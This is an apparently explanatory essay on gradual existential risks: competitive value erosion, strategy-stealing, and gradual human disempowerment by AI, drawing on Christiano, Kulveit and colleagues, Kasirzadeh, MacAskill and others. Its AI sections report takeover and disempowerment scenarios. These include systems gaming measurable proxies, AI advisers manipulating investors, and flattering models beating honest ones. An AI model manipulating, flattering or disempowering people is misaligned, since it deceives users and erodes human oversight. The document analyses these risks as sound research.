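Shulman's reply is a special case of a general argument that Christiano later called the strategy-stealing assumption. For any plan a rival uses to gain influence over the future, people with good values can use a similar one while keeping their own goals. A group that starts with 10% of the world's resources should then end up with about 10% of the influence.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain two-player games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both would win, which is impossible. The proof works because both players want the same kind of thing and have the same moves available, and neither condition is guaranteed in a contest over the future.

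Keeping one's share of influence also doesn't guarantee a good future. If everyone uses up nine tenths of what they own to keep up, their shares stay the same but they are all much poorer.

Carlsmith separated these two problems in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. Some contests leave every side worse off than an available alternative would. Examples are arms races and colonisation races between civilisations that all want to use what they win. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these contests because every side has a reason to agree to stop. He is more worried about rivals who have an advantage that good people can't copy.

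His main example is the locust, which wants to burn resources to expand. Someone who wants to make paperclips would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, because a burnt galaxy can't be made into paperclips, so they would welcome a treaty. A locust has no other use for the galaxy, so it would gain nothing from a treaty.

A toy model from an online debate shows how much a race to expand could waste. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns, and its share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total burned. If both want to end up with as much as possible, each does best to burn a quarter of a galaxy. They then split the second galaxy evenly and end up with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed to split it evenly without racing, they would have had 1 each.

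If one player is a locust that cares only about the new galaxy, it burns its whole half of the old one. The other player's best response is to burn about 0.21 of the old galaxy, which wins it 29% of the new one and leaves it with 0.59 of a galaxy in all. It could instead use strategy-stealing and burn its whole half too, but it would then have half of the new galaxy and nothing left of the old one, a total of only 0.5.

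In the model, burning more fuel always wins more territory. But if Sandberg is right about the limits on speed, both players would soon reach a point where extra fuel gained them almost nothing, and the locust would lose most of its advantage.

Carlsmith described other advantages rivals may have that don't depend on fuel. A rival may be willing to lie or break agreements. The fastest way to build probes might involve miserable workers, and the Eudaimonians could copy that method only by causing the misery they want to prevent. They may also have frail biological humans to protect, or take time to consider whether their plans are right while others go ahead.

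In the discussion afterwards, Carlsmith admitted that he was cheating a little by choosing the rival, since nobody may ever hold the values that would beat ours. But he thinks competition itself may push agents toward such values, because those who come to want growth for its own sake gain an advantage over those who want it for something else. He was also unsure how bad a locust world would be. Locusts would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent, and if consciousness comes with intelligence, they might have experiences of some kind. By the end he regretted the word "locust", which makes them sound like pests. He still thought such a world could plausibly be very bad, and that this was reason enough not to simply let competition run.

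### Do values ever stop evolving?

A contributor to the EA Forum has argued that good values face a disadvantage even without locusts. Shulman's plan assumes that people can make sure their successors share their goals without using many resources. But successors may be new kinds of mind rather than exact copies, and correcting errors in a file doesn't show how a redesigned mind will behave. People who care what their successors value therefore have to run checks that people who are happy for any successor to be powerful can skip.

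In Shulman's example, if the Eudaimonians spent just ten years testing each new design while their rivals launched immediately, a single redesign would use up the entire 10-light-year advantage they have in the most favourable direction.

The contributor cites the historical example of countries whose colonies broke away. Some of those colonies became very influential, which gave the founding countries influence even though they had lost control. Competition might therefore favour parents who pass on some of their values but don't insist on all of them. If so, values would keep changing under competition indefinitely, and the contributor gave this a probability of at least 30%.

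The consequences would not all be bad. Selection would also work against a mind with one fixed and worthless goal, because that mind would have to devote just as many resources to checking its successors. The contributor guessed that a future run by the products of continuing competition would be about 10% as good as one in which humans stayed in control. The starting point could also matter, since animals today still have traits from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition since then.

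This argument is strongest while technology is still changing. Hanson and Sandberg both assume that it has stopped, in which case each probe can be an exact copy of the last, with no new design to check. Their work also suggests that colonists may wait until then to leave. In Hanson's model, successful colonists don't leave home in earnest until growth there slows. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year to increase speed by one part in a billion. He infers that rational competitors might not launch until their technology is mature.

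If they do wait, Shulman's plan has a good chance of working, but only for whoever is rich and powerful at the time. Sandberg finds that when two groups start from the same place with the same technology, the one with more resources normally wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. The probes would then carry whatever values that group still had at launch, after long competition at home.

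## Could artificial intelligence bring about such a loss within decades?

Nobody has yet copied a human mind or sent a probe to another star, so the argument so far concerns technology that may be far off. Since 2019, several writers have restated it for artificial intelligence. Their version requires only competing companies and states, and AI systems that do most work better and more cheaply than people. The loss they describe could therefore start sooner than the one Bostrom describes, which requires uploads or something equivalent.

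### Getting what can be measured

Christiano described one such future in a March 2019 post, *What failure looks like*. In the first of his two scenarios, which he calls "going out with a whimper", society becomes very good at pursuing whatever it can measure and gradually loses control over everything else. He doubts that an AI catastrophe would begin with a powerful, malicious machine that surprises everyone.

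Machine learning finds strategies by trial and error, so it works best for goals that someone can score quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no one can quickly score the help. Christiano draws the same distinction between reported and actual crimes, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

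Suppose victims in a city report 800 burglaries a month, and the police use software that tests changes in procedure and keeps those that lower the number. Extra patrols lower it by 20. A longer report form, which makes many victims give up halfway, lowers it by 200. The software keeps the form, and reported burglaries fall, although the form makes residents no safer.

Christiano expects that, for a while, people would catch mistakes like this one and choose better measures. But as the systems became more complex, finding their faults would become too hard for human reasoning, and people would delegate that task too, to systems that also pursue something measurable. Advisers might then manipulate investors in hugely profitable companies into believing that their profits were changing the world.

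Most people might never agree that something has gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and the loss of control would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the situation to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. That decision would be hard to reverse because almost everyone doing the work would oppose reversing it.

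This scenario assumes that researchers fail at what Christiano calls intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Competition might also help more than he expects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress could cause, argues that customers will probably prefer honest and reliable models, so competition should favour honesty. It cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. However, customers can only choose models that seem honest, and where they can't check the answers, a model that flatters them may do better than one that corrects them.

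### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose their influence even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

Their argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, however imperfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. A factory needs workers well enough to turn up, and an army needs soldiers willing to fight, so a government that ruins its population soon lacks both. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

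Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which calculation to run. If AI systems can do both, institutions may no longer need people for either.

The economy is the clearest case. In the United States, about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. People earn money by producing things, and their spending determines what the economy produces next. If AI systems do the work, most people lose that income, and therefore their influence over production, unless someone redistributes the proceeds.

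Companies would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. Like an upload, a new copy of an AI system needs no schooling. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. The expectation of automation speeds it up, because young people and employers stop investing in skills that may soon be worthless, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

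Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that workers are safe.

Culture depends on people too. Beliefs, songs and customs compete for human attention and spread from person to person. An ideology that destroys its followers eventually has no one left to spread it, which has limited the damage any ideology could do. If AI systems came to write, recommend and respond to most of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who held it.

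Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like an emotionally volatile character who called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. A pattern can therefore spread through training data without anyone intending it. But people posted the conversations because they found them fascinating or alarming, so its spread still depended on a human audience.

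Like Bostrom, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute loss. They compare relative disempowerment with the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate art and reach more people than before but remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford basic necessities.

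### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens' taxes and military service. Rentier states, which live mainly on oil revenue, suggest that the reverse can also happen, since their governments can pay off powerful groups and take less notice of everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues fear that profits from AI could have the same effect.

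Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. After automation, its total income triples, but wages fall to a quarter of what they were.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,850 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 45 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 570 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 7% |

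If a tenth of workers went on strike for a year before automation, the government would lose 18 in wage taxes, or 7% of its revenue, and much more once idle factories stopped making profits. After automation, the same strike would cost the government 4.5, less than 1% of its revenue.

If the government pays 400 of its new revenue to citizens whose wages have fallen, their income after tax is 505, compared with 420 before the fall. But almost 80% of that income is now a payment the government could cut. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. People have used the state to fix an economic problem, which leaves them dependent on a government that no longer depends on them.

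The payment could shrink without any official being cruel. If a rival country spends its AI revenue on weapons and computing, the government has a reason each year to do the same. Citizens could protest, but the government would have less to fear from them if machines did the work of the police and the army. Even dictators have needed people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Elections might continue while politicians increasingly relied on AI systems to explain existing laws and to recommend and draft new ones.

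Other examples suggest that political rights can outlast the need that helped create them. Retired people do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet democratic governments treat them fairly generously, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. But both examples come from states that still rely on human workers, soldiers and officials, most of whom expect to retire one day. The comparison with rentier states is therefore some evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for its size in a state that needed hardly anyone.

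### Why one institution might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the same connections that might let a healthy state restrain the economy, or a healthy culture restrain the state. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise lobby against limits on automation, then use the additional profits to lobby harder. Governments and producers of culture would meanwhile be automating for their own reasons.

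*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests a further cause within government. If AI systems allocate resources to whatever attracts attention, officials begin to see human deliberation as a slow and expensive step, and they remove it. The paper calls this the primary mechanism of disempowerment, but that is a conjecture about a world around 2049. The broader argument doesn't depend on it, because competition between states would also reward governments that remove slow steps.

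People might instead keep their influence as owners of shares and land. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners could lose relative power than that they would be ruined.

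*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses the same process, using Dafoe's term "value erosion". It says that competition has usually been good for people, since it lowers prices and rewards useful ideas, but that it could become harmful once institutions no longer need human participation. People would voluntarily hand over one function after another to AI systems that were better at it, and competition might make them do so whether or not the result was good for them.

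The paper also argues that this could happen quickly, because it predicts that AI will bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, while people will think and hold meetings at the same speed as before. It compares this to living through the technological changes of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. However, it also predicts that AI systems will help rivals reach agreements. For example, two AI delegates could show each other their countries' secrets, work out a deal, and then forget everything except the deal.

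Few of these writers offer dates. The AI researcher Andrew Critch did in 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. He estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to the years between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die in the following decade. These numbers are one person's judgement, and others who accept the same mechanism could reasonably choose very different ones.

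### A slow decline that ends in a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a gradual process, but one that ends in irreversible collapse. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until an event triggers the collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking computer systems. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

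The years before the blackout resemble gradual disempowerment, but the scenario does not end as a whimper, in which the power stays on and the economy may keep growing. Under Bostrom's 2002 classification, Kasirzadeh's collapse would be a crunch if the survivors never rebuilt, or a bang if nobody survived. Better protection for power grids would help against the blackout, but it would not stop people from handing over their work and decisions.

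Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more closely connected, and points to COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think a global collapse would be permanent.

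### Would people let it happen?

In all these scenarios, people lose control of their society with little resistance. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this implausible in *Why do we need social singularity?* He criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for treating technology as the force that drives history while society only reacts. The feedback in their scenarios always makes matters worse, but he argues that in a real society some of it would slow the process, because people who lose their jobs or freedom organise and resist.

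English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to spoil training data, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI during its 2023 strike. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. He can imagine a political divide between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has harmed.

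Resistance could begin before the technology is ready. People who believe a prediction of disempowerment have a reason to act, and their actions might prevent it from coming true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

He also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls the technology and what people say about it. Such differences can last a very long time, as differences in railway track width have. Britain settled its dispute over track widths by an act of Parliament in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width become the standard.

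These are good reasons to expect a less orderly future than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but weaker reasons to expect a better one. Jedlička himself notes that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. The writers' strike hurt film studios because the studios needed writers. If software could produce scripts that audiences liked as much, a strike would cost the studios very little. People therefore have the most power to resist while institutions still need them, which may be before most people see a reason to resist.

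Differences between countries could strengthen the pressure. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. But once its rivals have gone through, a country that stays outside can be at a serious disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 study by MacInnes and others, which found that "what is effective becomes mandatory" when states compete.

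Not everyone would want to resist, either. Jedlička cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Adults who are attached to an AI companion may defend the companies that provide it. Others may react against systems that seem to limit their freedom. Jedlička expects both responses to add to political conflict.

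Jedlička allows that the gradual scenarios might unfold for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. His disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore mostly about how likely the outcome is and how smoothly it would come about. He gives little reason to doubt that the incentives they describe exist.

Another objection is that successful alignment would solve the problem, because people could ask an obedient superintelligent AI what to do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that people will have to make some decisions before such systems exist. Obedience may also be a problem, because an obedient AI serves whoever owns it. Competing companies would each use their AI to replace staff and lobby for weaker rules. The owners might all regret the result, like the music lovers in the earlier example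 who can't go back to music. Still, better advice might help them see where their separate choices were leading and negotiate an alternative.

### What studies of AI systems show so far

Some researchers have begun to test parts of the mechanism. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an AI assistant helps one person in a simple grid world with a bystander present. The bystander lost influence in 96% of the generated settings when the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and help with the person's goal, and in 27% when it instead tried to increase the person's general ability to affect the world.

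An assistant can thus serve its user well while unintentionally leaving somebody else with less control. This is one step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But the simulated bystander can't complain, vote or buy an assistant of their own, so the percentages don't show how often the same thing would happen in a society. The rate also didn't rise consistently as the assistant became more capable.

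*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines people's real-life use of language models for cases in which a conversation leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acting against what they care about. It distinguishes these cases from mere deference. For example, a traveller who takes the train a chatbot recommends defers to it without being harmed in any of these ways.

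The link to gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis. If teams of people and AI systems produce work that reflects human values less well than people working alone would, and if the teams outcompete those people, a growing share of important work will drift away from those values. Evidence that some conversations distort people's judgement supports part of the first condition. It doesn't show that these teams win more business, or that the effects add up across an economy. *Who's in Charge?* treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and widespread than what happens in a single conversation.

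The process would also be hard to recognise from statistics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of national output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But a rise in either number could mean that people were getting more of what they wanted. A doctor who lets software read her scans may have more influence over her patients' health than before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that nobody has yet developed a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. It warns that people might not notice the small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

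### Losing influence and losing value

Kulveit and colleagues describe permanent human disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. They judge institutions by whether they satisfy what humans want, so by that measure a world that humans can't influence has gone badly wrong. Kasirzadeh also refers to "humanity", though she adds that this doesn't make other sentient beings less important. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe isn't limited to humans, so humans could lose control forever without one if whoever took over made good use of the future.

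Suppose that AI systems run the Earth in 2200. They are conscious, have friends, and write music they love. They treat the remaining humans kindly but don't let them decide anything important. The humans might resent this, and might have a just complaint about how it came about. But most of what people value would still exist, and there might be far more of it than today.

The argument that disempowerment would lead to a whimper therefore needs the further premise that the systems that replace humans would be unconscious or would do hardly anything worthwhile. Christiano leaves room for doubt about this, since in his scenario people can reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes are much worse than those of corporate shareholders or corrupt officials. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy devoted to calculations that no human understands, for goals that matter to no human.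 Whether such an economy has any value depends on whether anyone in it experiences anything, and competitive pressure and the loss of human influence could occur either way.

Humans could also lose most of what they value while remaining in charge. A parliament might still vote on every law after its members had stopped understanding the laws, and citizens might spend their lives in virtual worlds, with artificial companions and drugs that kept them content. Human control would then be only formal. The world could also go wrong if humans kept real control but used it badly.

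*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the owners of AI systems will profit from designing them to be as productive as possible, and may train them to say they have no feelings, whether or not that is true. It compares these systems with broiler chickens. Breeders have selected the birds to grow about four times as fast as they did in the 1950s, and farms slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year. Humans have remained in control of the industry throughout. If digital workers could suffer and their owners treated them similarly, most of the experience in the world might be misery, even if its human citizens were rich, well informed and free to vote.

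## Is the process too slow to deserve attention now?

Someone can accept that competition might one day remove most of what people value and still see no reason to worry about it this century. They might think the loss is thousands of years away, or that later generations will see it coming and know better what to do. They might also think engineered plagues, nuclear war or hostile AI could kill everyone much sooner, so people should deal with those dangers first.

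These claims are separate, so answering one may not answer the others. For example, if digital minds would evolve quickly, it doesn't follow that people alive today should act rather than leave the problem to their grandchildren.

### How long selection would take

In 2002, Bostrom considered the worry that humanity might become less intelligent over many generations because, in some places, people with more intellectual achievements have fewer children. He replied that natural genetic evolution in humans is far too slow for this to matter, since other developments, such as genetic engineering, will overtake it. The same reply applies to any whimper that depends on humans evolving through ordinary births.

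The argument that the process is too slow to matter now doesn't work for minds that copy themselves, because their generations could be very short. Suppose two types start with equal numbers, and one leaves 1% more descendants in each generation. After *n* generations, it outnumbers the other by 1.01ⁿ to 1. The ratio reaches 100 to 1 after ln 100 / ln 1.01, or about 463, generations. At 25 years a generation, that takes about 11,600 years, roughly the time since people began farming. If a generation lasts a day, it takes about 15 months.

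| Advantage per generation | Generations needed to reach 100 to 1 | At 25 years each | At one week each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,608 | 115,000 years | 88 years | 13 years |
| 1% | 463 | 11,600 years | 9 years | 15 months |
| 10% | 49 | 1,200 years | 11 months | 7 weeks |

A type that starts out rare needs more time, but not vastly more. If one mind in a million initially belongs to the type with the 1% advantage, its descendants outnumber the rest by 100 to 1 after 1,852 generations, or about five years of daily copying. The population doesn't have to grow, because new copies can replace old ones on the same computers.

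The calculation assumes that the advantage stays the same and applies to every generation. The second assumption fits an employer who decides each morning which uploads to copy, but not the earlier example of two groups whose wealth grows by 5% and 4% a year. There, the faster group's wealth takes 481 years to grow a hundredfold relative to the slower group's, however often its members copy themselves, because competition through savings depends on how fast the economy grows. If both growth rates were ten times as high, the same change would take 67 years.

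The loss could be thousands of years away or very close, depending on who is competing and how. If the competitors are uploads, we can't count on the process being slow. Another version of the argument concerns AI systems rather than uploads, and some of its supporters expect the process to finish within decades.

### Giving things up in advance

Some losses could come before selection has any effect because, as Bostrom noted, those who expect to be outcompeted may give up worthwhile activities in advance.

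Suppose a country has a three-day weekend and its main rival has none. Economists forecast that in thirty years the rival will be rich enough to dictate terms, so the government abolishes the weekend now. The country loses its weekend thirty years before the forecast date, while the two countries are still equally rich and populous and competition has not yet eliminated anyone.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar pressure on ethical rules. Countries that protect the environment or legally protect digital beings may grow more slowly than countries that do neither. The less scrupulous countries would gain ground, and the others might lower their standards to keep up.

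Foresight doesn't always have this effect. A cellist whose property is secure, and who doesn't mind owning a shrinking share of the world's wealth, has no reason to stop playing. Stopping now would only bring forward the loss she fears. A government that fears conquest has a much better reason to make the sacrifice, and so do settlers who want to reach unclaimed star systems before their rivals.

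They may also intend the sacrifice to be temporary, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, who put off living well until the race for galaxies is over. The loss becomes permanent only if the race never ends, or if the people who made the sacrifice no longer want what they gave up. Anticipation can therefore explain why a loss might begin early, but not why it would last.

### Leaving the problem to later generations

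Bostrom would leave hostile extraterrestrials to later generations because nobody can do anything about them now. He thinks the evolutionary whimper needs attention sooner, since near-term choices may make it unavoidable. Whether to wait therefore depends on the date of the last good chance to prevent the harm, which may come long before the harm itself. A government can leave a problem to its successors if they will have at least as good a chance of solving it.

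*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that people should leave many problems to the far more capable AI systems it predicts. For example, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today will add little to what those systems find later. The paper also says there is limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, since both will probably arrive late.

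But it argues that it may be too late to deal with some other problems by the time such help is available, and it lists new competitive pressures, the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space as possible cases. Early rules can last a long time. The last significant international agreement on outer space has been in force, effectively unchanged, for nearly sixty years. Governments may reach major new ones by about 2027. Treaties and institutions also take years to negotiate, and better advice might not speed this up much.

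Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to agree to them afterwards. For example, two countries racing to build superintelligent AI might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of owning everything, so they could agree in advance that the winner will share.

Later generations would also need to want to solve the problem. If competition changes what people value, the decision will fall to those who did well under competition, or to minds they designed. They may fully understand the process and see nothing wrong with it. People who expect their descendants to be wiser have a good reason to leave the decision to them, but also a reason to make sure they will still be able to choose.

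### What would make a gradual loss irreversible?

Writers on the long-term future call a lasting outcome of this kind "lock-in". *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the word for when some feature of the world, typically a bad one, becomes stable for centuries or longer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say a feature becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards.

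Suppose that in 2150 observers see an even chance that conscious beings will hold most of the galaxy in the year 100,000. A company then launches self-copying probes that don't need conscious beings, and the observers lower their estimate to one in fifty. A bad outcome became locked in during 2150 by Finnveden and his colleagues' definition, although the galaxy is still empty and nobody on Earth has lost anything.

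William MacAskill quotes this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) but prefers the term in his title. An event has persistent path-dependent effects if history could easily have gone differently, the effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they predictably change how good the future is likely to be. He is responding to the view that the effects of everything we do, except preventing extinction, will eventually "wash out".

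History seems to support those people, since no empire or moral code has lasted very long on a cosmic scale. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball bounces unpredictably before settling in one slot. Rulers have lost control because they died, because they couldn't choose their successors' values, and because new technology disrupted their plans. Digital minds need not die, and designers could choose their values. The supply of disruptive inventions might also eventually run out. If so, past change is a poor guide to how much the future will change.

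A gradual loss could become irreversible because nobody wants to reverse it. People who can edit their own minds could give themselves preferences that they would also want to keep. MacAskill's example is someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and wants to keep that preference. A company could similarly design workers who want only to work and want to stay that way. MacAskill also suggests that moral progress may depend on new people growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' views. Designers who gave every new mind the values of the time would remove that source of change.

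Distance could have the same effect. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. A radio signal sent a year after launch to recall the probes would take another 99 years to reach them, and one sent a century after launch would take another 9,900 years. The recall would then work only if the probes complied.

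If defenders also had a large advantage over attackers, whoever settled a star system could keep it indefinitely. Defenders might surround it with dust that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light. Forethought points out that the initial allocation of star systems would then matter enormously, whether they went to whoever arrived first or to the highest bidder.

Such a race may begin soon. In a podcast episode published in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to keep its rivals out of space. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it.

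Dependence on the new system is a weaker barrier to going back. If machines have done all the surgery for a century, no human surgeon will be ready to replace them, but machines that can operate on people can probably also teach people to operate. Digital minds are even easier to bring back, because someone could store an uploaded cellist in the year 3000 and run her again in the year 8000, which nobody can do for an extinct animal. Dependence means that going back takes extra resources, and under strong competition even a small amount may be too much. It makes the loss permanent only if the competition is also permanent, or if nobody with the necessary resources wants to go back.

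Many of the mechanisms that MacAskill describes could equally prevent a whimper. A dominant power might build an AI system to enforce a constitution, keep copies of it in several places, and regularly consult the original version to check that later ones still had the same goals. This would be terrible if the constitution were bad, but a good one might protect music and friendship from competition for as long as the system lasted. Concentrated power would also reduce the competition that causes a whimper. If power became concentrated soon, slow selection might never have enough time to work, and the values of whoever was in power would matter more. A whimper is therefore most likely if competition continues for a long time, or if it lasts long enough to change people's values and the result then becomes fixed.

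The point of no return could come before any technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. After twenty steps it would have lasted about ten million years. If each step had a 95% chance of success, the chance of getting that far would be 36%. But at 70% it would be less than one in a thousand, so the argument depends on rulers becoming far better at staying in power than they have ever been.

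### Should faster dangers come first?

Extinction would kill everyone alive and leave no one to prevent a whimper later. Some measures against extinction are well understood. Bostrom's 2002 list includes mapping asteroids that pass near the Earth, monitoring diseases and stockpiling treatments. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Future Matters, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that reducing the risk of extinction will often be highly cost-effective, as long as we have some understanding of how to do it.

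A danger isn't more important just because it comes earlier. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction this century and, if humanity survives, a 20% chance of a whimper. The chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point raises this to 72.8%, while lowering the risk of a whimper by one point raises it to 72.9%. The two improvements are almost equally valuable, even if the whimper would come ten thousand years later.

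The case for putting extinction first therefore needs another premise, such as that extinction risk is easier to reduce by a percentage point than the risk of a whimper, or that work on the whimper can wait without becoming harder. If both are true, people should clearly begin with extinction. But if the best opportunity to prevent a whimper will close in the same few decades, it no longer matters that the whimper itself would come later, and the choice depends on how much each kind of work can achieve.

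Sometimes the same decision affects the risks of both sudden catastrophe and gradual loss. In an AI race, companies and countries can gain an advantage by taking short cuts on safety, which makes a sudden catastrophe more likely, or by giving up other values for speed. Bostrom thought that both a nanotechnology arms race and "evolution into oblivion" might require a coordinated global strategy. He recommended that states gradually stop relying on their own strength for security and build an international system that could prevent arms races. Work on such a system would address both dangers.

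In other cases, protection against the faster danger could make the slower one worse. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early, partly because it could help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. But if AI systems gradually take over the work that gives people influence, an early arrival would start that process sooner. Similarly, MacAskill notes that widespread surveillance could help a government prevent bioterrorism but also help it stay in power. A generation that focused only on preventing extinction might permanently settle other questions without meaning to.

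MacAskill also doubts that human extinction would leave this part of the universe permanently empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that extraterrestrials would one day settle the region at around 50%. It would then stay empty in at most about a quarter of cases, so preventing extinction would mostly affect who lives here. These numbers are guesses, and they are relevant only to the case for putting extinction first because of its effect on the far future. The harm to the people who would die is the same either way.

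His point about AI takeover doesn't depend on such guesses. AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the distant future must think that human civilisation would be better than theirs. So they can't dismiss whimpers by claiming that nobody can judge or influence how good a distant civilisation will be.

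Bostrom's rule for setting priorities, which he called Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. A whimper is an existential disaster by definition, so the rule covers whimpers as well as extinction and doesn't put extinction first.

MacAskill and Assadi think the rule is still too narrow. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), they argue that focusing only on existential risk makes sense only if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. In *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, they add that values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in this century, and that people could influence whether this happens, when, and what becomes locked in.

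A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Against Maxipok* replied that most lasting changes for the worse would leave a future less than 10% as good as it could have been. Such changes would then be existential catastrophes, and Maxipok would still cover them. Both sides would want to prevent a complete whimper, so the disagreement hardly matters there. It matters more for a partial loss, for example if competition left half of the universe to a good civilisation and half to a worthless one. That loss might not count under Maxipok, although it could be larger than everything humans have achieved so far.

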